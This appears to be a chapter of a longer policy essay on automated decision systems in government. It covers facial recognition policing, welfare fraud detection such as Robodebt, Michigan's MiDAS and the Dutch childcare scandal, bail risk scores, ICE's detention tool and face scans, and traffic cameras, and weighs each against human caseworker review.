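Police still rely on their general common-law powers to use face recognition, within the limits of human rights, equality and data protection law. The government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025. In June 2026 Big Brother Watch was still asking the Metropolitan Police to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament legislates, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Garbett,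 a Green Party politician who says she isn't opposed to technology in general, also calls for a pause.

The Metropolitan Police has kept expanding its use of live facial recognition. It announced more deployments in autumn 2025 despite a legal challenge (Biometric Update, *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*), and planned to put fixed cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) said the force was "rushing ahead" without regulation. In practice, the police still decide most of the matters that worried the Court of Appeal, though they now have to write their rules down first.

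### The case for the police

Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, argues that policing will fail if criminals use new technology and the police can't, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). The 962 arrests give his argument some support. More than a quarter concerned violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. In Croydon, the cameras found a man wanted for a rape the previous November and a woman who had avoided a court for more than 20 years. Officers made an arrest every 35 minutes on average, which would be hard to match by searching on foot with photographs.

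The force also says that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. This is weaker evidence, because crime may have fallen for other reasons, and comparing two years in one place can't rule those out. The arrest figures also don't show how many of these people police would have found anyway.

Face recognition should also be compared with the eyewitnesses police often relied on before it. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined the first 250 convictions that DNA evidence overturned in the United States and found that eyewitnesses had identified the wrong person in 190 of them. Neither that count nor the fifteen or so known wrongful arrests involving face recognition gives an error rate. But in studies of real line-ups, roughly one witness in five picks a filler, someone the police included and know to be innocent. A good algorithm with a clear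 picture is probably better at recognising a stranger than most people are.

The comparison works best for live cameras, where the software searches a list of some thousands of people and an officer talks to whoever it finds. A search of millions of photographs can pick out someone the police had no other reason to suspect, a mistake that eyewitnesses seldom made. Without the software, no detective in North Dakota would have had any reason to think of Angela Lipps. A bank teller in Fargo might have picked the wrong woman from a line-up, but the police would already have had some reason to suspect that woman, and she would probably have lived nearby.

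## Welfare systems with and without caseworkers

Several welfare agencies have routinely accused people first and left them to find the evidence, as the police did with Angela Lipps. When an agency stops paying caseworkers to investigate mismatches in its data, claimants have to investigate them instead, usually with worse records than the agency could obtain.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid the country's benefits, had for years compared the income claimants declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch could mean that the department had overpaid someone, or only that the two figures covered different dates. Before 2015, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing the largest and most suspicious. An officer read the file and contacted the claimant. If that didn't explain the mismatch, the officer required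 the employer to provide more precise pay details.

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to claimants. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, investigated the scheme under the former judge Catherine Holmes, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of its report. The department treated the tax office's figure as correct unless the claimant disproved it. A letter told the claimant to go online and explain the difference. If the claimant didn't reply, or had no evidence that the department accepted, software divided the employer's total evenly across the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. The software did the same if the claimant confirmed the total, and nobody warned claimants that confirming it could create a debt. The department could then add a 10% penalty, deduct repayments from current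 benefits, take tax refunds and send in debt collectors.

The department planned 866,857 of these reviews for three past financial years, for which officers had already reviewed about 60,000 files. In September 2016 it went from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files its officers had reviewed in a year. The officers had already dealt with the biggest mismatches, and the royal commission thought those had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. Officials nevertheless assumed that the remaining mismatches would yield a great deal more.

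Claimants had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had since closed. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had made contact, so officials could have predicted that most debts would come from averaging. By late January 2017 the department had raised such debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

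### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose Mia earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she receives benefits, earns nothing and reports her earnings correctly. In this simplified version of the rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 100 a fortnight. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her 26,000 during the year, and the software divides that by 26.

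| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned per fortnight | 2,000 | 0 |
| What the software assumes she earned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | Full rate |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | 450 |

The software calculates that Mia was 900 over the limit in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. It charges her half of that, 450, for each fortnight. The total is 5,850, or 6,435 with the penalty, although she owes nothing.

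If Mia's employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the same software would have put all her wages in the first half of the year and found no debt. But employers only had to report wages by financial year. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual work or move in and out of jobs. Officers had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, often after the claimant agreed that the result matched their real earnings. An officer could have cleared Mia with a phone call of a few minutes.

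Using averaging to prove a debt was also illegal. Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

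### Why so many objections failed

Officials began objecting to the robodebt scheme before it existed, and Macdonald (2023) collects their warnings in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In November 2014 David Mason, a manager at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, called the proposal "flawed" because the law required officials to assess income for each fortnight. Several colleagues agreed, and the department's lawyers had similar doubts.

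The paper that went to Cabinet in March 2015 nevertheless said that the scheme needed no new law, and it didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. The early objectors had a real chance of delaying the scheme, but his assurance removed their reason to try. The commission blamed a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure on staff, among other causes. It cleared Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, who had relied on his department's advice about a budget submission with 51 proposals.

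Compliance officers could see the problem in individual files. In early 2016, before the online system launched, Colleen Taylor told her superiors that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, emailed staff that the way they assessed income had not changed. Taylor replied that someone was misleading Campbell. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor got a meeting with senior officials but retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change.

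Taylor is the sort of official that defenders of discretion have in mind, but she could do very little. Lipsky's caseworkers can quietly drop a case because nothing happens to the claimant until they act. The online system could issue a debt to someone who didn't answer the letter, whether or not any officer agreed with it.

Senior staff resisted changing the Robodebt scheme because the budget depended on carrying out more reviews, according to evidence in The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022). A public service inquiry later found that employees felt unable to raise risks and that their seniors often saw criticism as delay, as InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) reports.

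People who appealed often won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times reports that the tribunal refused to accept debts based on averaging in 431 cases and accepted them in 114. The department obeyed each ruling for the person involved but kept using averaging for everyone else. It never appealed the rulings, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, hardly anyone outside the department knew how often it was losing.

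The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she hadn't read one of the key rulings. She said a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The staff had other work, but since the department could send 20,000 letters a week, it could presumably have assigned someone to read Carney's decisions.

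The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, investigated the scheme in early 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services who had emailed her own concerns about averaging two years before, intentionally misled the investigation. The Ombudsman's report criticised how the system worked but said that its rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then quoted it to people who disagreed. This is a problem for those who, like Ben Green, would rather rely on institutions than on individual reviewers, because an outside body that depends on an agency for information can end up endorsing a bad system, and its endorsement can carry more weight than any caseworker's.

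Two claimants sued in the Federal Court in 2019. The department tried to end the first case by recalculating the woman's debt as zero, but the lawsuits also led it to ask the government's most senior legal adviser about averaging. He advised in September that averaged figures could not prove a debt without other evidence, and the government stopped relying on them alone in November. Several of the royal commission's 57 recommendations are meant to stop departments from ignoring tribunal rulings again.

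Robodebt didn't save much labour. The website worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries and explain debts rather than check them. The budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), including the A$475 million that about 125,000 registered claimants will share.

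### Michigan, with and without investigators

Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare comparison between fraud findings made by software alone and those involving staff. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports. According to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the system sent a questionnaire to an electronic mailbox that the person might have had no reason to check, gave them 10 days to answer and then sent a letter charging them with fraud. After another 30 days it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

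Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency found fraud in more than 26,000 cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average, and charged a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in roughly a year, so the agency had little financial reason to doubt the findings.

A small discrepancy could lead to a finding of fraud. Northern Express describes a claimant, Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. The agency asked for weekly earnings, so she divided each payment in half. Her employer had reported what she earned each week, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

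In 2017, Michigan finished reviewing the unemployment fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015, when it stopped letting a computer decide fraud cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| | Decided by computer | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
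| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that the often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the comparison doesn't show that investigators halved the errors. The agency didn't say how the software chose which cases to refer. If 85 of every 100 flags were false in both groups, and the investigators kept all 15 true ones, they could have kept only about 12 false flags to finish with 44% of their findings wrong. They would have had to dismiss 86% of the false flags. Allegheny County's call workers, who did well compared with most reviewers, overrode 43% of mistaken labels. Michigan's investigators may have been twice as good at catching mistakes, but it seems more likely that they received a smaller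 share of false flags.

The figures also leave out 4,955 findings that people had already contested on appeal. In most of the reversed cases, the state said, claimants had still received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The computer was very bad at detecting fraud, but its record on overpayments was much better.

Most of the investigators' mistakes came from averaging wages, as Robodebt's did, but over a shorter period. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a three-month quarter and so assumed that they were working in weeks when they claimed benefits. All other reasons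 account for about 1,900 reversals, or 13% of the cases reviewed. Until the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, an investigator who followed it carefully would have repeated the mistake in case after case.

The University of Michigan (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. They waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

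Officials themselves handled many of the cases in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and families suffered at least as badly as in Australia. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated at least 26,000 parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

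From 2013 a model helped to choose which applications to check by scoring the risk that they contained mistakes, and parents who weren't Dutch got higher scores. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the system gave this official no reason for the score. An official who knows only that an application scored high has little basis for questioning the score and a strong reason to expect mistakes.

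The worst harm came after the check, from how officials interpreted the law. If a parent left out a signature, or couldn't prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare costs herself, officials demanded the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had received 9,000 euros and couldn't document 300 euros of her own costs would owe all 9,000. The country's highest court for such disputes accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Officials also dealt with families in groups, and stopped payments to about 300 parents because they suspected fraud at the childminding agency the parents used.

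Politicians demanded tougher checks after Dutch television reported in 2013 on a real fraud, in which gangs brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits they weren't entitled to. As in Australia, someone inside saw what was going wrong. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had wronged the families at the childminding agency and should compensate them, but her superiors set the advice aside. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed officials, ministers, parliament and the courts.

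The scandal is probably the strongest evidence that keeping caseworkers is not enough. They could read the files, but they were applying a rule that turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. Letting them ask for only the missing 300 euros would have done more good than any improvement to the score.

### SyRI and the secret second look

The Netherlands had another system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), in which officials also examined the software's findings. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it worked. Public bodies such as the tax authority, the police and city councils pooled their data about the residents they wanted to check. A separate foundation replaced names with codes and compared the data with a list of risk indicators. For example, a person who had several garages and had owned several vehicles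 might be hiding assets. The foundation restored the names only in suspicious cases and sent those cases to the social affairs ministry, which examined them before telling the public bodies whom to investigate.

This is somewhat like Garfinkel's sniffer dog, since ministry officials received names only where the software had found something. But SyRI could draw on 17 categories of data, and nobody outside the government could find out what it searched for. The government kept the risk model, the algorithm and the ministry's method of examination secret, even from the judges, arguing that fraudsters would use the information to avoid detection.

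In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud is important and that it makes sense to use new technology for it, but they found that the law didn't strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy, in large part because of the secrecy. Without knowing the method, neither the court nor the people whose data was used could tell how many false flags the ministry's examination had removed, if any.

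van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that the judgment says little about fraud detection in general, because it depends so much on the details of SyRI. Dutch cities have since become more open. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied one that publishes a register of its algorithms, including software that applies the written rules on benefits to a claim before a caseworker makes the decision. They asked eight people, among them city staff and ombudsmen, to map what could go wrong. The participants identified several hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including a wrongful refusal that the claimant has no way to contest. These are possible failures, and the study didn't count how often any of them happen.

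### Child benefit and travel records

Britain's tax department, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit payments to about 23,000 families in 2025 because travel records suggested they had emigrated. The records could show a departure without a return, for example when a family flew out of Belfast for a holiday and came home through Dublin.

Payroll records would have shown that many of these parents were still working in Britain. But HMRC had removed the payroll checks, a decision that the National Audit Office linked to a lack of experienced staff, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026). HMRC seems to have stopped payments to 23,000 families, some of whom had moved abroad, although the newspaper describes all of them as wrongly losing their benefits.

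A shortage of officials usually limits enforcement, but at HMRC it led to more. Stopping payments took fewer staff than checking whether they should be stopped, so the department cut back on the checks. The same thing had already happened on a larger scale in Australia, where the predicted savings depended on keeping officers out of the process.

### The agencies' case

Welfare agencies do overpay people by large amounts. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it overpaid £9.5 billion, or 3.3% of its spending on benefits, in the year to March 2025. Some people who received Robodebt letters had in fact been overpaid. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that the National Audit Office criticised HMRC but thought it was right to look for innovative solutions. No agency can afford to have a caseworker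 check every claim, and Australia's old system, in which software found mismatches and officers investigated the worst 20,000, was a sensible use of data.

A score that only decides which claims to review can be useful even when it is usually wrong. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims a British algorithm had marked as high-risk were legitimate. Suppose an agency with an equally accurate score has 100,000 claims, 4,000 of them overpaid, and enough staff to review 3,000. Staff would find about 120 overpayments by reviewing claims at random, and 1,000 by reviewing the 3,000 with the highest scores. If the agency instead sent all 3,000 of those people an automatic demand for money, as Robodebt did, 2,000 of them would owe nothing.

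The 2,000 people still have to go through a review, which may mean finding old documents and taking time off work. The review is much more harmful if the agency stops their payments in the meantime. It can also fall more heavily on some groups. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. Its own analysis, released in 2024, found that the model selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that a person always makes the final decision. If the caseworkers are good, that protects people from losing money, but some groups still have to answer extra questions.

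Similar findings have come from other countries. In Sweden, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports found in 2024 that the social insurance agency's model wrongly flagged women, migrants and people on low incomes more often than others. In Denmark, Amnesty International criticised the benefits agency the same year for models that could single out people with foreign ties. French campaigners obtained the code of older models from the family benefits agency and showed that low income or unemployment raised a person's score. The French agency's partial answer is that people whose incomes keep changing are overpaid more often because they have more to report. The score may therefore be accurate, but the burden of being flagged will still fall mainly on the poor.

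Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model for choosing which welfare applicants to investigate, as reporters from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described in 2025. The city used only 15 pieces of information about each applicant, left out nationality, consulted claimants and corrected the model when tests showed bias against migrants. In a live trial in 2023, the model was biased against Dutch citizens and women instead. It also sent more people for investigation than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them, so the city dropped it and let the caseworkers carry on.

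## What followed when scores and cameras were meant to reduce overreach

Amsterdam dropped its model after a live trial produced disappointing results. Other governments introduced scores and cameras hoping to spare people jail, roadside stops or an official's prejudice, and then kept them for years. Garfinkel argues that software can intrude less than people do, but this depends on the tool continuing to do the job the agency bought it for.

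### Bail scores in Kentucky and New Jersey

American reformers promoted pretrial risk scores largely as a way to jail fewer people. Under cash bail, a dangerous defendant with money can go home while a harmless one without it stays in jail. The reformers argued that judges could release more people without requiring cash bail if they knew who was likely to come back to court.

Kentucky judges already saw defendants' risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. The scores stayed the same, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could measure the effect of the advice alone. Judges decided against money bail 10 to 15 percentage points more often in cases with a recommendation, an increase of about 50%. Another version of the paper reports an effect of 30–40% in borderline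 cases. Black defendants gained less than white defendants with identical scores, mostly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the advice.

Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that pretrial releases rose only slightly after the state's 2011 risk-assessment law. The increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Defendants also missed court and committed new crimes more often after the law.

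New Jersey went much further. On 1 January 2017 it almost abolished cash bail and began using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the score tested in the Dane County trial. Judges set bail as an initial condition only three times that year. The new law also let them jail dangerous defendants without bail and set deadlines for hearings and trials. The table shows the number of people in jail awaiting trial, as reported in the New Jersey Judiciary's *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants*.

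| Date | People in jail awaiting trial |
|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 9,235 |
| End of 2016, just before the reform | 7,271 |
| June 2019 | 4,997 |
| June 2025 | 6,661 |

Nearly half of the fall between 2015 and 2019 came before the reform began. Some of that may be due to the reform, because courts tried out parts of it and trained their staff in late 2016. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) accounts for the earlier decline by projecting the trend from 2009 to mid-2016 into 2017 and comparing the projection with what happened. Among people arrested on more serious charges, courts kept 7% in jail after the final decision on release, compared with a predicted 22%.

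It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the score. The score does sort people by risk. According to the New Jersey Judiciary, fewer than 12% of defendants with the lowest score who were released between 2021 and 2023 were charged with a new offence, compared with more than 61% of those with the highest. But in Dane County the same score didn't reduce the judge's mistakes, and ending cash bail would have freed people who couldn't pay, whatever their score. On one day in 2012, more than 1,500 people were in New Jersey's jails because they couldn't post bail of $2,500 or less. The Judiciary has counted fewer than 100 such people in each of five recent years.

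Paperwork may also have contributed to the rise in releases without conditions. Most of the extra people released this way had received a summons, which lets someone go home with a court date, rather than a warrant, which puts them in jail until they see a judge. An officer could issue a summons without looking up a score. To get a warrant before the reform, an officer took the person's fingerprints and phoned a court official. After the reform, the officer also had to generate a risk report and usually have a supervisor or prosecutor review it.

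The score's effect also depended on a threshold that officials could change. At first, the attorney general's guidelines let police seek a warrant for anyone who scored 4 or more out of 6. In May 2017 the attorney general lowered this to 3, although nobody had changed the formula or found that defendants had become more dangerous. In the second half of that year, the share of serious cases that began with a warrant rose back towards its old level, and Anderson and colleagues think the new threshold may be why. The legislature has since also required court staff to recommend against release for people accused of certain gun offences.

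In New Jersey, a recommendation alone isn't enough to jail someone. A prosecutor has to ask for detention, and a judge has to agree after a hearing. In the first half of 2025, judges refused 38% of the requests they decided.

The state has no similar check on supervision. The number of defendants on pretrial monitoring rose from 18,741 in 2018 to 45,794 in January 2025. At the lightest level they make a monthly phone call, and at the strictest they may have to wear a GPS tag or stay at home. Of 19,463 people charged on a warrant in the first half of 2025, courts released only 1,727 without monitoring. The judiciary attributes the increase to longer waits for trial since the pandemic and a recovery in the number of warrants. Most people would rather report to an officer than sit in jail, so monitoring is an improvement for those who would otherwise be detained. But some monitored defendants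 would have paid a modest bail under the old system and gone home unsupervised.

### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people for deportation, has used the Risk Classification Assessment for more than a decade. This program rates how likely a person is to endanger the public or disappear, and recommends what to do with them. According to *Disappearance of discretionary detention*, the tool was supposed to strongly discourage officers from detaining people who posed little risk. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first to publish how it worked.

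The federal district court in Manhattan (S.D.N.Y.) set out the tool's alleged history in *Velesaca v. Decker*. The tool could originally recommend release, release on bond, or detention without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017, so the tool could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) learned from records it requested in 2018 that officers had to override the tool manually to release someone. According to an NYCLU court filing (2020), ICE had also changed the ratings so that they classed significantly more people as risks.

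An invented example shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose ICE arrests 100 people, the original tool recommends releasing 40 and detaining 60, and officers depart from one recommendation in ten, in either direction.

| | Original settings | Release option removed | Release option removed and officers discouraged from overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the tool recommends releasing | 40 | 0 | 0 |
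| Share of recommendations overridden | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| People released | 42 | 10 | 2 |

Under the original settings, officers release 36 of the 40 and another 6 of the 60. After the change they are just as independent as before, but releases fall by three-quarters because releasing someone now means contradicting the computer instead of agreeing with it. If managers also make clear that they dislike overrides, officers release hardly anyone.

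In New York, ICE officers released about 30–40% of the people they had discretion to release in 2013 and 2014, but about 1–2% in 2018 and 2019, according to an analysis of ICE data described in Midpage's case summary, *Velesaca v. Wolf*. A change in whom ICE arrested probably doesn't explain the drop, because the NYCLU found that releases also fell among people the tool rated as low risk, from about 47% before June 2017 to 3% afterwards.

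The software was not the only cause. The lawsuit alleged that ICE's New York office had adopted a blanket policy against release around the same time, which ICE denied. The tool had also been a weak restraint before anyone tampered with it. In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, reported that the tool was time-consuming and ineffective in determining whom to release.

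The law at issue required officers to decide each case individually, and a program that returns the same result for everyone can't help them do that. This is true even if, as ICE can argue, an elected government is entitled to detain more people than its predecessor did. The program did produce a record showing that an officer had completed a risk assessment for each person detained.

In 2020 the court ordered the New York office to end the practice and make individual decisions within 48 hours of arrest, according to the ACLU. Later that year an ICE witness testified that the agency had identified no policy it needed to change, and it was still using the altered tool. The two sides settled in 2022. Lawyers for the detainees returned to court in March 2025 with ICE's own figures, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) summarises. Between January 2024 and February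 2025, a period mostly under President Biden, the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody. A judge then ordered ICE to follow the settlement, as The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013 the Chicago police began piloting the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. Morris (2016) reports that social workers were originally meant to reach them before they shot someone or were shot. According to Digital Trends, Christopher Mallette, who ran the city's violence reduction strategy, told people on the list that they could get help but would go to jail if they didn't keep in line, an approach he called "the carrot and the stick".

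*Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study by the research organisation RAND, evaluated the pilot by comparing people on the list with others who had similar records but weren't on it. People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one.

The model may have correctly picked out future gunmen using information that the researchers' matching missed. Saunders and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some officers used the list to find suspects in unsolved shootings. They also thought it unclear how officers were meant to use the predictions. A district commander who receives a list of names but no social workers will probably use the list for police work.

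Whether arrests for shootings are overreach depends partly on whether the police have the right people, and *Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student thesis at Duke University, gives some reason to doubt that they did. It compared people just inside the cut-off for the list with similar people just outside it. Those inside were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges, and people with earlier drug arrests accounted for most of the difference. One explanation is that police arrested them on weaker evidence, though a single thesis can't settle the matter.

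The police replied that RAND had tested a very early version, which had since "evolved greatly", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The program had also grown by 2017, when the city published scores for nearly 400,000 people, although most of the scores were not high. The police stopped using the scores in November 2019. Chicago's inspector general later criticised them partly because an arrest could raise someone's score even if it never led to a conviction.

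### Traffic cameras and the stops they might replace

There is a stronger case that cameras are fairer than the officers they might replace, and cameras can't search a car or shoot anyone. *Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (2024), by Wenfei Xu and colleagues, tested the fairness of speed cameras in Chicago, using phone location data to estimate the racial makeup of drivers on each street. On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the speed camera tickets but made up about 70% of the people police stopped.

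A city that wants speed cameras to replace police stops has to restrict the stops as well. Chicago already had speed cameras in 2015, when its police reported about 86,000 traffic stops. By 2019 they reported nearly 600,000. The cameras didn't cause the increase. Police had agreed to tighter rules on stopping pedestrians, and critics believe they turned to drivers instead.

In Queensland, staff at the camera supplier check what the camera software flags, a minister told the Queensland Parliament, and the state's revenue office checks again before it issues a fine. These checks remove most of the flags, but neither reviewer decides how many cars the cameras should photograph.

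Smy, a journalist at the motoring site CarExpert, reports that revenue from traffic fines in Queensland tripled to A$464.3 million in the last financial year before the audit. Phone and seatbelt cameras led to 114,000 fines in 2024. At roughly A$1,200 each, these come to about A$137 million, less than a third of the total, and some drivers won't have paid. Speed and red-light offences must account for much of the rest.

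In the first year of seatbelt cameras in New South Wales, the software flagged 85,328 possible offences and drivers received 72,104 fines, according to *AI Enforcement Cameras Lead to Over $100 Million in Fines*. Reviewers there rejected about 16% of flags, compared with about 96% in Queensland. The totals alone don't explain the difference. The software in New South Wales may be stricter about what it passes on to reviewers, the state's reviewers may be more willing to fine people, or the two states may count flags at different stages.

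Supporters could reasonably accept many more fines if the roads became safer. Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that the state's auditors couldn't determine whether the cameras had achieved that. The Queensland Audit Office found that the state's transport department had specific controls for its camera program but no department-wide arrangements for overseeing the ethical risks of AI. The cameras have at least been used only for traffic offences, whereas some other image databases have been put to wider uses.

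### Linked records and face scans in immigration enforcement

ICE's current systems are relevant here, though nobody presented them as a way to restrain the agency. They combine most of the capabilities described so far, and ICE wants to arrest as many people as it can. Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, said in May 2025 that the goal was at least 3,000 arrests a day.

In April 2025 ICE hired Palantir, an American data company, to build ImmigrationOS for about $30 million. The contract documents describe software that helps officials choose whom to arrest, follows each case to deportation, and tracks who has left the country voluntarily. Another Palantir tool, called ELITE, gives agents a map of possible targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current, according to a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media.

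Much of the value comes from joining records that different offices used to keep separately. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE has 12 AI applications in use and is building a common layer that connects data from its investigators, deportation officers and other agencies. An agent who once had to ask another office for a file and wait for someone there to decide whether to share it may now find it in a search. The search bypasses the person who might have refused, even though nobody has automated a decision.

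Agencies can also use records more widely than the people in them expect. In January 2026 an immigration agent in Maine told a woman who was filming him that she would go into a "nice little database". DHS denied keeping a database of domestic terrorists. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from a lawsuit by people who observed ICE in Maine, which show how ICE's records about a person can feed into screening at the border. An ordinary case record could therefore have the same effect as a special list of protesters.

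The face-scanning app Mobile Fortify lets an agent photograph someone in the street and search government databases for their name and immigration status. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) reported that the app relies on technology border officials had used to check travellers. A DHS document obtained by 404 Media says that people cannot decline a scan and that the government keeps the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents used the app during a campaign in Minnesota in early 2026, and that the city of Minneapolis estimates they made 4,000 arrests in that campaign.

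Mobile Fortify's search is harder to get right than London's because it reportedly covers some 200 million images. The Metropolitan Police's cameras raised ten false alerts in about three million faces. If each watchlist held about 17,000 people, as in Ilford, that is about one mistake in every five billion comparisons. At the same error rate, Mobile Fortify would return a stranger's name in about one in 25 scans of people who aren't in the database. The real figure could be much lower, because agents take the picture from close up and ICE can set a stricter match threshold. DHS says the app uses a deliberately high threshold and searches only limited immigration records.

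Agents still choose whom to stop, scan and arrest, but it is less clear how much they question a result. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, says ICE told the committee that it treats a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status, and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. If so, ICE has given up the check on the street that seems to protect people in London. An immigration judge may later catch a false match, but ICE can deport some people without a hearing before a judge.

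*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE now plans to offer a face-scanning app to police at potentially more than 1,000 other agencies. The shortage of agents would then no longer limit how many people the government can check.

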